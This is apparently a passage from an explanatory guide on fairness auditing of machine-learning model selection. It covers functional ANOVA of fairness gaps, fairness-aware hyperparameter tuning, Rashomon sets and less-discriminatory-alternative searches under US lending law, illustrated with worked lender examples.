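The overall mean, m, is 0.16. The main effect of regularisation, f(r), is the average for that strength minus the overall mean, which gives +0.09 for weak and −0.09 for strong. Likewise, g(t) is −0.01 for threshold A and +0.01 for threshold B. The interaction, h(r, t), is what remains. For weak regularisation and threshold A, it is 0.20 − 0.16 − 0.09 + 0.01 = −0.04. It is also −0.04 for strong regularisation and threshold B, and +0.04 in the other two cells.

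The variance of the four gaps is the average squared distance from 0.16, or (0.04² + 0.06² + 0.14² + 0.12²) / 4 = 0.0098. Squaring and averaging each term separately gives its part of that total:

- regularisation: 0.09² = 0.0081, or about 83%
- threshold: 0.01² = 0.0001, or about 1%
- interaction: 0.04² = 0.0016, or about 16%

The parts add up to the total because each strength occurs equally often with each threshold. With more choices, the total is V = Σ V_U, where U runs over each individual choice, pair, triple and so on, and each effect's share of the total is V_U / V. A grid of d choices has 2^d − 1 such effects.

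The 1% understates how much the threshold matters. Moving from A to B widens the gap by 0.10 under weak regularisation and narrows it by 0.06 under strong regularisation. These effects nearly cancel when averaged, so most of the threshold's influence is in its interaction with regularisation. A tool that showed only the main effects would hide this.

Few teams can train every combination of more than a handful of choices. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes the usual solution. The analyst trains some of the combinations and fits a regression model, called a surrogate model, that predicts the score from the settings. The analyst then divides the variance of the surrogate's predictions over the whole space among the settings. These shares are only as reliable as the surrogate's predictions.

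### Nine decisions and 61,440 pipelines

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) applies functional ANOVA to a far larger grid. It borrows multiverse analysis from psychology, where researchers worried about unreliable findings rerun a study under every plausible combination of analysis decisions. The paper does the same for a machine-learning pipeline and records a fairness metric for each combination. One purpose is to expose decisions that people make out of habit, such as taking the logarithm of an income column.

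The data came from the American Community Survey and covered people under 65 who earned less than $30,000 a year. The models predicted whether a person had public health insurance. Race was the protected attribute, and the fairness metric was the equalized odds difference.

| Decision | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Whether to leave out race, sex or both as features | 4 |
| Which small racial groups to drop from the training data | 5 |
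| Whether to rescale numerical features | 2 |
| How to group ages into bands | 4 |
| How to group incomes into bands | 4 |
| How to turn categories into numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| How to stratify the train-test split | 4 |
| Cutoff for the final prediction | 3 |

Multiplying the options gives 61,440 pipelines. Their equalized odds differences ran from 0 to 1, the full range of the metric. Performance, measured by F1 score (which combines precision with the true positive rate), was only weakly related to the equalized odds difference, with a correlation of 0.149. Most pipelines had similar F1 scores but very different fairness gaps.

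Three of the 511 possible effects accounted for about 77% of the variance in the metric. The largest was the choice of how to stratify the train-test split, meaning which characteristics to keep in the same proportions in the training and test sets. It accounted for 37.5% of the variance, the interaction between stratification and the cutoff for 31.3%, and the cutoff alone for 8.1%. No other effect exceeded 0.8%.

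The interaction between the cutoff and the data split is large enough to reverse the advice about which cutoff to use. Labelling only the lowest-scoring tenth of people as lacking coverage produced an average gap of 0.99, the worst result of all, when the split was stratified by the outcome. Under the other three ways of splitting the data, the same cutoff gave the smallest average gaps, between 0.21 and 0.25.

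Stratification is a routine step, so it is odd that it mattered most. The split decides who is in both the training and test data, so part of its effect may come from how the team measured the model and not from the model itself. Noise from tiny racial groups may also contribute, although Simson and colleagues found much the same ranking when they repeated the analysis with five different random seeds. They studied only one use case, so they make no general claim about which decisions matter.

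The result also fits poorly with the argument for the selection requirement, which began with differences between types of model. In this grid, model type was not among the ten largest effects by itself, and the interactions in that list that involved it each explained less than 1%. But every model used its default hyperparameters, so the study doesn't show how much tuning would have mattered.

Simson and colleagues also tested whether a smaller experiment would have been enough. They drew random samples of the pipelines, repeated the functional ANOVA on each, and compared the shares with those from the full grid. With 1% samples, about 614 pipelines each, the Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the few large shares, averaged 0.996. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the effects, averaged 0.529 because the samples ranked the many tiny effects badly. It rose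 to 0.937 with 20% samples. A small random sample can therefore identify the decisions that matter most, but it ranks the rest poorly.

### Tuning with fairness in view

The evidence on hyperparameters comes mainly from work on automated tuning. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021) adapted Bayesian optimisation, a standard search method, to keep the fairness gap within a limit. Bayesian optimisation fits a surrogate model to the results of the settings tried so far and uses it to pick the next ones. The ordinary version chooses settings with a high expected improvement, EI(x). The adapted version maximises EI(x) · P(c(x) ≤ ε), where the second factor is the probability that the fairness gap c(x) stays within the limit ε.

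To find out which hyperparameters affected fairness, they used random search instead. They collected 1,000 configurations for each combination of four algorithms and three datasets, then used functional ANOVA to measure how much of the variance in demographic parity difference each hyperparameter explained. The hyperparameters that control regularisation tended to explain the most. These were maximum tree depth for random forests, regularisation strength for linear models, and either a weight penalty or the number of boosting rounds for boosted trees. In neural networks the initial learning rate explained the most, and they argue that it acts as a regulariser when the length of training is fixed.

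They then ran a check that more studies should copy. On census data, they fixed the most important hyperparameter at its default value and drew new configurations. Fewer of these met the fairness limit, as one would expect if that hyperparameter had influenced the gap.

Their proposed explanation is that regularisation shrinks the weight on the protected attribute and on features correlated with it. For a linear model whose protected attribute is uncorrelated with the other features, they show that the demographic parity difference cannot exceed the share of people whose scores are close enough to the threshold for the protected attribute's weight to change their outcome. Shrinking that weight lowers this limit because it can change the outcome for fewer people.

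Regularisation may also shrink the fairness gap by making a model ignore its inputs and predict the same outcome for everyone. Perrone and colleagues point out that such a model satisfies every fairness definition they use. If the lender approved all 1,000 people in its test data, the true and false positive rates would be 1 in both groups and all three fairness gaps would be zero. But the model would be right only 60% of the time, because 400 of those people defaulted. A functional ANOVA of the gap alone would attribute the smaller gap to regularisation without showing the loss of accuracy.

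Their experiments suggest that this problem arises in practice. When they tuned random forests on census data, random search found models within the fairness limit only at about 76.3% accuracy, which a model can reach by always predicting the more common outcome. Random search also supplied the data for the functional ANOVA, so some of regularisation's share may come from models that had almost stopped distinguishing between people. Such models can't be the full explanation, because the fairness-aware search found more accurate ones within the limit. In a reoffending prediction task, a random forest's fairness gap could fall from 0.13 to 0.04 with a loss of two percentage points of accuracy.

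The loss in performance is not always so small. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) reports that, in its case study, adding fairness to one search method improved the fairness measure by 137% and reduced predictive performance by 14%. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, measures unequal treatment through the models' Shapley values. Decision trees with one or two levels treated groups more equally than deeper ones, and the inequality rose with complexity before levelling off. Either explanation fits that pattern, because a one-level tree can hardly distinguish between people.

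A simple precaution is to analyse only models accurate enough to use. Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*, built this into a tool called Parfait-ML. The tool starts from the default settings and changes one hyperparameter at a time, searching for both the most and the least biased configurations. By default, it allows accuracy to fall at most one percentage point below that of the default model.

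With random forests on census data and sex as the protected attribute, the tool produced an average of 603 valid configurations per four-hour run. Their accuracy ranged from 83% to 85.7%, while their equal opportunity difference ranged from 4.8% to 32.3%. Models that always gave the same answer cannot explain this spread in equal opportunity difference.

To explain the spread, Parfait-ML clusters the configurations by accuracy and bias, then trains a small decision tree to predict a configuration's cluster from its hyperparameters. In this case the tree split mainly on two hyperparameters. The more biased forests tended to limit each split to a small random subset of features, or to require a minimum weight of training examples in each leaf. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suggest that a minimum leaf size favours the better-represented group because each leaf predicts whatever is most common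 in it. The same two hyperparameters stood out when race was the protected attribute, and on other datasets.

A minimum leaf size is a form of regularisation, since it stops a tree from fitting a few unusual cases, yet here it was associated with larger gaps. This complicates the earlier finding about regularisation and makes "regularise more" unsafe as general advice. The decision tree also shows the direction of the effect, which functional ANOVA does not. However, it doesn't reliably show how common biased configurations are, because the search targets extremes.

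### Dividing one gap among the settings

Variance shares describe a whole grid, but someone auditing a particular model may want to know how its settings produced its own gap. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies the method behind SHAP to this kind of question, with hyperparameters in place of features. Its "ablation" version compares a chosen configuration with a baseline, such as the default settings. It switches the settings from one to the other in every possible order and averages the change in score that each setting causes.

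If the lender's baseline is threshold A with weak regularisation and it chooses threshold B with strong regularisation, the gap falls by 0.16, from 0.20 to 0.04. Changing the regularisation first lowers the gap by 0.10, and then changing the threshold lowers it by 0.06. Changing the threshold first raises the gap by 0.10, and then changing the regularisation lowers it by 0.26. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are −0.18 for regularisation and +0.02 for the threshold, which again add up to −0.16.

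Wever and colleagues also define a "tunability" version, which asks how much the best available value of each setting could improve on the baseline. An older method, the ablation path, makes whichever single change helps most, then the next most helpful, and so on. All four methods give different answers for the same four gaps:

| Method | Regularisation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA, main effects | 83% of the variance | 1% of the variance |
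| Ablation path | Narrows the gap by 0.10 | Narrows it by 0.06 |
| HyperSHAP, ablation | Narrows the gap by 0.18 | Widens it by 0.02 |
| HyperSHAP, tunability | Could narrow it by 0.13 | Could narrow it by 0.03 |

All of these are valid, because each method measures something different. But a company could choose the method that suited it and truthfully report either that its threshold had narrowed the gap or that the threshold had barely mattered. A tool should state which method and baseline it used.

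Nobody seems to have published an application of HyperSHAP to a fairness metric. Wever and colleagues tested it on predictive performance. Their score averages a measure over individual predictions, so it would need a small change to handle a fairness gap, which compares groups. The Shapley calculation itself works for any number that the team can compute for each configuration. Nobody will know how stable the results are until somebody tries the method on real fairness data.

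Work on tuning for several objectives comes closer. In *Hyperparameter Importance Analysis for Multi-Objective AutoML*, Theodorakopoulos, Stahl and Lindauer (2024) rescaled error and the fairness gap to run from 0 to 1, then combined them into one score, w · error + (1 − w) · gap. They repeated the importance analysis for many values of w. Their fairness experiment used neural networks on census data and measured the gap as the demographic parity difference between racial groups.

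According to functional ANOVA, the learning rate and the number of neurons mattered at every trade-off between error and fairness, while other settings gained or lost importance as the trade-off weight w changed. A setting called beta_1, which controls how much the training algorithm relies on past steps, was important for reasons Theodorakopoulos and colleagues could not explain. Functional ANOVA linked beta_1 mainly to error, while ablation paths linked it more to fairness. The researchers attribute most of this disagreement to the nature of the two methods and acknowledge that there is no ground truth to check either against.

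Two newer papers extend the idea but don't test it on fairness, at least in their main examples. Theodorakopoulos, Wever and Lindauer (2026), in *Dynamic Hyperparameter Importance for Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, run HyperSHAP during the search to focus it on the settings that matter for the current trade-off and hold the others fixed. They name fairness as a motive, but their illustration trades accuracy against training time. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) argues that functional ANOVA doesn't show whether to raise or lower a setting, and proposes a model that predicts both importance and tuning patterns across datasets. For fairness, a tool can address this objection simply by printing the average gap for each option beside the shares, as the lender's first table does.

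### What the shares depend on

Each choice's share of the variance depends on which options are in the grid. Suppose the lender had tried medium regularisation instead of weak, with gaps of 0.12 under threshold A and 0.06 under threshold B, and the two models with strong regularisation were unchanged. The threshold's share would rise from 1% to 90%, and regularisation's would be 10%. The total variance would also fall from 0.0098 to 0.0010, so the threshold would have a large share of a small total. Simson and colleagues likewise warn that relative importance means little without the overall amount of variation. *SigOpt Mulch* (2023), which describes a commercial tuning system, cautions that importance scores depend on the search space, the task and the metric.

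The number of values a setting can take also affects how much of the variance functional ANOVA attributes to it. Wever and colleagues give an example in which two settings each add one point to the score at their best value and nothing otherwise. If one has two possible values and the other has ten, functional ANOVA attributes about 74% of the variance to the first and 26% to the second, even though both are worth the same to someone choosing a model.

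A share describes the average over all the combinations, so it may not hold for the model in use. *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020) compared functional ANOVA with a local measure that starts from the best configuration and changes one setting at a time. The learning rate ranked as most important by the local measure but not by functional ANOVA. In the lender's grid, the model with threshold A and weak regularisation has a gap of 0.20. Someone who rejects it because of that gap might blame the threshold, but switching to threshold B would raise the gap to 0.30.

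Functional ANOVA explains why some models have larger gaps than others, but not the gap they have in common. If past prejudice in the lender's records adds 0.04 to the gap of every model, that 0.04 is part of the mean and does not affect any factor's share of the variance. A team could correctly report that regularisation explains 83% of the variance and still not mention the main cause of the gap, which is the data.

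**The sign of the gap.** Most fairness metrics drop the sign of the gap between groups, which can make two changes appear to interact when their effects only add. Suppose group A's true positive rate exceeds group B's by 0.10, and each of two changes reduces this difference by 0.10. Either change alone brings the difference to zero, and both together bring it to −0.10. Each change explains half the variance in the signed difference. The absolute difference is 0.10 with neither change or both, and zero with just one, so the interaction explains all of its variance. With two groups, it is better to analyse the signed difference in each rate and combine the differences into a metric afterwards.

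*Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) finds that a few configurations with very high errors distort the importance of individual hyperparameters, and recommends analysing only the best performers. Filtering by accuracy also removes the models that treat everyone alike, but it leaves gaps in the grid of configurations, so the simple averages no longer add up exactly. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues mention PED-ANOVA, an ANOVA variant better suited to analysing parts of a search space.

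**How the search picked its candidates.** Analysing the log of the search that produced the model is not a substitute for the experiment if the search was adaptive. An adaptive search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, so its log is not a representative sample. Suppose a search for small gaps tried threshold B with strong regularisation 85 times and each of the other three combinations five times. In the raw log, the average gap is 0.15 for threshold A and about 0.05 for threshold B, so B appears much fairer. In the full grid, B's average gap is slightly larger than A's.

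Fitting a surrogate to the log helps only where the log contains enough data. Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*, showed that Bayesian optimisation leaves the surrogate unreliable in regions it has sampled too little. A plot of a hyperparameter's average effect gives those regions as much weight as the well-explored ones. They draw confidence bands around the plot and identify the parts of the space where the estimates are reliable. In a thesis, Moosbauer describes another approach, which changes the search so that its log can support reliable explanations. Simson and colleagues consider logs from adaptive searches unsuitable for this purpose, and Theodorakopoulos and colleagues sampled their configurations at random to avoid the problem.

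The lender's selection record lists the search space and the candidates, but it should also include how the search chose between them. Without that information, nobody can tell whether the 60 candidates are fit for this kind of analysis.

In *Predicting Fairness of ML Software Configurations*, Robles Herrera, Monjezi and colleagues (2024) trained regression models to predict a configuration's fairness from its hyperparameters alone. On a fixed dataset, the best models explained at least 95% of the variation in 40% of cases. When they predicted results for census data from one year later, they were highly accurate in only 20% of cases. A lender that retrains its model every year shouldn't assume that each choice still accounts for the same share of the fairness gap as last year.

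### A procedure and its computing cost

These steps would give the lender a defensible account of how its choices influenced the gap.

1. List the choices, including the habitual ones such as how to fill in missing incomes and how to split the data. Fix the plausible options for each before looking at any fairness results. Steps that correct bias can be choices too, as *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* (2024) notes.
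2. Choose the fairness metric and the lowest acceptable accuracy.
3. Train every combination, or a random sample of them, separately from the search for the best model. Use several random seeds and treat the seed as another choice. If the seed has a large share, much of the variation is luck.
4. Store the counts for each group and calculate the metric from those.
5. Run functional ANOVA twice, once on all the models and once on those that are accurate enough to use. Report the mean gap, the range and the total variance with the shares, and include the interactions.
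6. For the largest effects, show the average gap for each option or pair of options.
7. Return to the chosen model, change one choice at a time and retrain. This shows which single changes would have narrowed its gap.
8. Check the main finding on data that played no part in the analysis. Simson and colleagues warn against simply adopting the combination with the smallest gap.

Step 4 is useful because published formulas are not always safe to copy. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues print a formula for the true positive rate that divides by the size of the group instead of the number of people in it with a positive outcome. In the lender's test data, this would turn an equal opportunity difference of 0.10 into 0.21. Theodorakopoulos and colleagues print a demographic parity formula that divides by the size of the whole dataset instead of each group, which would turn 0.25 into 0.125. The code for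 both papers may well be right, and readers who have the counts can check the results themselves.

If the lender considers three types of model, four strengths of regularisation, three ways of handling missing incomes, four ways of splitting the data, and whether to use postcodes, there are 288 combinations, or 1,440 models to train with five seeds each. Trying three approval thresholds triples the number of scores but needs no further training, because the lender can apply each threshold to the same predicted probabilities. The table gives the training time for one machine that trains one model at a time. Its last row is for a grid the size of Simson and colleagues', also with the thresholds applied after training.

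| Analysis | Models to train | At 10 seconds each | At 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time from the chosen model, five seeds | 60 | 10 minutes | 2.5 days |
| Random fifth of the lender's grid | 288 | 48 minutes | 12 days |
| Lender's whole grid, five seeds | 1,440 | 4 hours | 60 days |
| Grid of 61,440 pipelines | 20,480 | 57 hours | 2.3 years |

With a few thousand loans and boosted trees, the lender should run its whole grid. It shouldn't rely on the finding that a 1% sample was enough, because that sample contained about 614 pipelines, while 1% of the lender's 864 combinations of settings and thresholds would be about nine. Perrone and colleagues used 1,000 configurations for each analysis and *SigOpt Mulch* used 1,024, so several hundred is probably a sensible minimum for a grid too large to run in full.

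The amount of computation HyperSHAP needs depends on the question. Comparing the chosen model with a baseline across the lender's five training choices takes at most 2⁵ = 32 models per seed. The tunability version needs a separate search for every subset of the settings, so Wever and colleagues suggest simulating the searches with a surrogate.

For a model that takes hours or days to train, testing one change at a time is the obvious place to start, even though it misses interactions between choices. Simson and colleagues also see value in exercises that need less computing. A team can keep the model fixed and vary only how it evaluates it, or write down the decisions it made and the alternatives it did not choose, which needs no computing.

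## Comparing the chosen model with equally accurate ones

An experiment like the lender's can show which choices widen or narrow the fairness gap on average, but not whether the deployed model's gap was avoidable. To determine that, the lender has to know which other models it could have deployed without losing accuracy. The selection requirement concerns the influence of model selection, which can only have affected the gap if another choice would have produced a different gap. If every usable model had an equal opportunity difference of 0.15, choosing among them had no effect on the gap, and the cause must be something the models share, such as the data.

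### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the way that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. It comes from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance lies within a stated tolerance of the best one. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, write it as

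R = {h ∈ H : M(h) ≥ M(h₀) − ε}

where H is the collection of candidates, M is a performance measure such as accuracy, h₀ is the best-performing candidate and ε is the tolerance.

Two further measures describe how far the models in the set disagree about individual people. Ambiguity is the share of the n people for whom at least one model in the set makes a different decision from h₀:

α = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

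Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that could change if the lender replaced h₀ with a single other model from the set:

D = max over h in R of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they agree. Ambiguity can count disagreements from a different model for each person, so it is never smaller than discrepancy. Neither measure takes group membership into account. A discrepancy of 0.05 could be spread evenly across groups or fall entirely on group B, so a fairness report also needs the gap for each model.

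Suppose a second lender trains 40 models and compares them on validation data for 1,000 past borrowers. In group A, 400 people repaid and 100 defaulted. In group B, 300 repaid and 200 defaulted. Five models come within one percentage point of the best accuracy, and the lender deploys Model 4, the most accurate.

| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B | Equal opportunity difference | Decisions that differ from Model 4 |
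|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 84 |
| 2 | 79.8% | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 66 |
| 3 | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 53 |
| 4 (deployed) | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 5 | 79.6% | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 58 |

The discrepancy is 84 / 1,000, or 0.084. If 143 people would get a different decision from at least one of the other four models, the ambiguity is 0.143. The decision for about one borrower in seven therefore depends on which of the five similar models the lender picked.

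Model 1 would approve 21 more of the repayers in group B than Model 4 would, and 16 fewer of those in group A. Model 4's lead in accuracy is weak by comparison. The two models make different predictions for 84 people. Model 4's prediction was correct for 45 of them and Model 1's for 39, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A report on Model 4 should carry a sentence like this one:

> The deployed model has an equal opportunity difference of 0.15. Of the 40 models trained, five came within one percentage point of the best validation accuracy. Their equal opportunity differences ranged from 0.04 to 0.19, and three were smaller than the deployed model's.

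Readers couldn't tell from the figure 0.15 alone whether the lender could have done better. The count of 40 also matters, because a range found among 40 models means something different from one found among five. The lender can give its reason for choosing Model 4 in the next sentence.

### Ranges measured on real data

Reporting such a range goes back to Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. Their method, FaiRS, searches directly for the extremes instead of training many models in the hope of finding them. It minimises and then maximises the disparity between groups while keeping the model's average loss under a limit. They argue that a bank may struggle to say how large a disparity is acceptable but can easily say what default rate it would accept. FaiRS needs only the existing model's average loss, so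 an auditor can use it without seeing that model's individual predictions.

The method was tested on COMPAS, the reoffending score discussed earlier. The good models were logistic regressions that used only a defendant's age and number of prior offences and had a training loss within 1% of COMPAS's. The table gives the average predicted risk for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants.

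| Defendants compared | Smallest among good models | Largest among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

In every row, the difference for COMPAS is above the whole range, so its level of performance did not require differences that large. The last two rows show that no model in this set removed the difference among people who did not reoffend, so an auditor who demanded no difference would have been asking for less accurate predictions or other inputs. COMPAS may not belong to the set, because Coston and colleagues lacked most of the features it uses, and the data leave out defendants who stayed in prison.

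Their second test used 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them and knew the outcomes only for those. Coston and colleagues simulated funding decisions and defaults to have an outcome for every applicant, then compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with the rest. Evaluating the models only on funded applicants understated the disparities. Both lenders in the examples have this problem because their records contain nobody they turned away. The range of 0.04 to 0.19 therefore describes only people who got loans, and the report should also say so.

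Models can differ this much even when nobody changes a setting. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, trained 50 copies of CheXNet, a neural network that detects signs of disease in chest X-rays. They varied only the random seed, which affected only the order of the training images. They measured overall performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For any one sign of disease, AUC varied by at most 0.023 across the 50 copies, but the gap in true positive rate between male and female patients varied by up to 0.226.

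The contrast is a little weaker than those two figures make it look. Some signs of disease had just over 50 test cases for each sex, so a single patient could move a rate by almost two percentage points. Forde and colleagues also set a separate decision threshold for each model. Unlike AUC, the true positive rate depends on that threshold, so differences in thresholds may account for some of the variation. Whatever its cause, a model's gap in true positive rates between the sexes would still have affected patients at a hospital that deployed the model.

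Forde and colleagues stress that people decide which differences matter when they pick a model. They discuss an earlier survey by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, who asked people to choose the fairest of three invented skin-cancer models. Most chose the one with 94% accuracy overall, 89% for women and 99% for men, over one with 91% overall, 90% for women and 92% for men. Forde and colleagues point out that the second model might be the better choice if the disease were breast cancer, because far more women than men get it and a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. Accuracy counts both errors the same. Forde and colleagues want developers to disclose their selection decisions and reasons so that others can hold them to account.

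### Less discriminatory alternatives

US discrimination law gave this comparison a practical use before machine learning researchers named it. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases:

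1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer may answer that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same goal, and that the employer could have found it without undue hardship.

A model with the same performance and a smaller gap is a candidate for the third step. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) asks researchers for efficient ways to find such models within the Rashomon set, because plaintiffs often have to prove that one exists. Some legal scholars argue that companies have a duty to search for these models before anyone sues.

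Lenders' practices vary. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Most of those who described a search said their firms removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models with different designs and choosing the fairest within a performance tolerance of 1% or 2%. Nearly every firm set the tolerance case by case, often after an argument between the people responsible for model performance and those responsible for fair lending. Some modelling teams would accept no loss of performance. One vendor objected that the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it.

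The second lender could make the same argument. If a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns, as in the earlier example, Model 4 earns the equivalent of 300 repaid loans (550 repaid, minus 5 × 50 defaults). Model 1 earns 250, because it approves 61 defaulters. Model 2 earns 278 and has less than half of Model 4's fairness gap. The lender could fairly say that Model 1 doesn't meet its business needs, but it would have to explain why it compared its candidates on accuracy rather than profit. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) concludes that no purely quantitative definition of the term is adequate and that the law must rely on a standard of reasonableness.

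Another dispute is about when a lender may stop looking, since one more model might always turn out fairer. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, treat this as a stopping problem. If training one more model costs c, and the firm values a one-unit reduction in disparity at b, it may stop once

b × (expected reduction from the next model) ≤ c

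The firm cannot know the expected reduction in the gap, so the algorithm calculates an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. This limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the firm can show it to a court. An outsider can work backwards from when a firm stopped to estimate how little it valued a smaller gap. The guarantee assumes that each model is an independent random draw from a fixed procedure, so it does not cover adaptive searches.

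Hays and colleagues tested this on public data about credit, employment and mortgages. Accuracy usually varied by less than five percentage points between the best and worst models, while the difference in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20 points. After about 60 models, each extra one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point. Training roughly 4 million models cost an estimated $165 in computing. But each dataset was a sample of 3,000 rows, and they expect models trained on a large bank's data to vary less and cost more.

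Retraining one kind of model also covers only some of the models a lender could choose. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this a "vertical" search and proposes comparing different kinds of model as well.

As of December 2026, federal agencies are abandoning the disparate-impact doctrine, but the law behind it is unsettled. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. As Black and colleagues note, this does not resolve whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and courts have consistently found that it does. The Education Department dropped its own rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing the doctrine in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't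 enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including those on lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes to Regulation B. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' arguments, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second such suit.

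A US lender could therefore still have to answer for a model like no. 47 or Model 4, but fewer federal officials will ask it to. This reduced oversight may matter more than the text of the law, because the people Black and colleagues interviewed said that routine examinations by regulators, rather than the threat of lawsuits, were the main reason their firms searched for alternatives and documented the search.

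### Choosing with several metrics in view

So far each comparison has used one fairness metric. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework* describes ManyFairHPO, a tool for teams that care about several. The tool first searches for models with the best available trade-offs between performance and four fairness metrics. People then examine where the metrics conflict and give each a weight. The tool picks the model with the lowest weighted sum, Σ wᵢ fᵢ, where each fᵢ is an error or a fairness gap.

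Searching on all the metrics at once produced trade-offs between performance and each single metric that were about as good as those from separate searches. Which metrics conflicted depended heavily on the dataset, so a team can't look up the conflicts in advance.

The demonstration uses records of nearly 30,000 law school applicants. An imagined university and its equality committee start by giving equal weight to performance and demographic parity, then compare two models with similar error rates. The first accepts 13% of Black applicants, and its acceptance rates differ by 18 percentage points between groups. The second accepts 8% of Black applicants and has a difference of 23 points, but it scores better on an individual fairness metric, which compares how the model treats similar people. The university and the committee worry that the first model admits more students who will struggle,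 and that these students' results might later count against their group. They settle on weights of 0.5 for performance, 0.2 for demographic parity and 0.3 for individual fairness.

Setting the weights after seeing the trade-offs makes some sense, because people can't say beforehand how much accuracy they will lose by narrowing the gap. But it also lets them adjust the weights until the model they favour is chosen. A selection record should therefore contain the first weights, the final ones and the reason for the change. The two parties in the case study were invented, so it doesn't show how real ones would behave.

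### What automated tools leave out

Many teams leave model search to automated machine learning (AutoML) software, which usually returns one best model. Woźnica and colleagues know of no AutoML framework that reports measures of the Rashomon set, shows how far near-best models differ in their explanations, or warns users about these differences. They built an open-source package, ARSA ML, that calculates these measures, and used it to benchmark the popular frameworks AutoGluon and H2O.

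The study started with 30 datasets, all with two possible outcomes, and dropped two after technical problems. AutoGluon and H2O each had two hours for each of four splits of the data. Rashomon sets were formed for six performance measures and seven tolerances, from 1% to 25% of the best score. Average AUC was almost equal, at 0.856 for AutoGluon and 0.852 for H2O. AutoGluon had higher accuracy on 24 datasets, and H2O had a higher true positive rate on 25.

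| | AutoGluon | H2O |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trained models in the Rashomon set | Larger | Smaller |
| Share of distinct prediction patterns in the set | Similar | Similar |
| Ambiguity and discrepancy | Lower | Higher at every tolerance |
| Agreement on the most important features | High for most datasets at small tolerances | Lower and more variable |

An AutoGluon user therefore tends to have many near-best models that behave alike, while an H2O user has fewer that disagree more. Two differences in the set-up weaken the comparison. Woźnica and colleagues capped H2O at 20 models because it kept running out of memory, which could partly explain its smaller sets. The cap is less likely to explain the greater disagreement, since adding models to a set can raise ambiguity and discrepancy but never lower them. More seriously, they calculated feature importance in different ways for the two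 frameworks, and even for different types of model within H2O, so some of the instability may come from the method.

The benchmark also did not measure fairness gaps. The package can find models that are near the best on two measures at once, and one of those measures could in principle be a fairness metric. A team that wanted the sentence about Model 4 would have to add the fairness metric itself.

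Freedom to choose among equally good models can be misused to obtain a reassuring explanation. Woźnica and colleagues propose an index of this risk, called XHack. For each feature f, it takes the share of models in the Rashomon set that rank f among their k most important features. The index subtracts the largest of these shares from 1:

XHack = 1 − max over f of (models in R that rank f in their top k) / (models in R)

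An XHack value of 0 shows only that all the models rank the same feature highly. This does not support their claim that a value of 0 guarantees the same explanation whichever model is chosen. Suppose all five of the second lender's models put missed payments in their top two. The other place goes to income in Models 1 and 2, time at the address in Model 3, and postcode in Models 4 and 5. XHack is 0 for k = 2, yet postcode, a possible proxy for ethnicity, is in the top two for only two of the five models. For fairness work, the share for each feature is more useful than the index, especially for suspected proxies.

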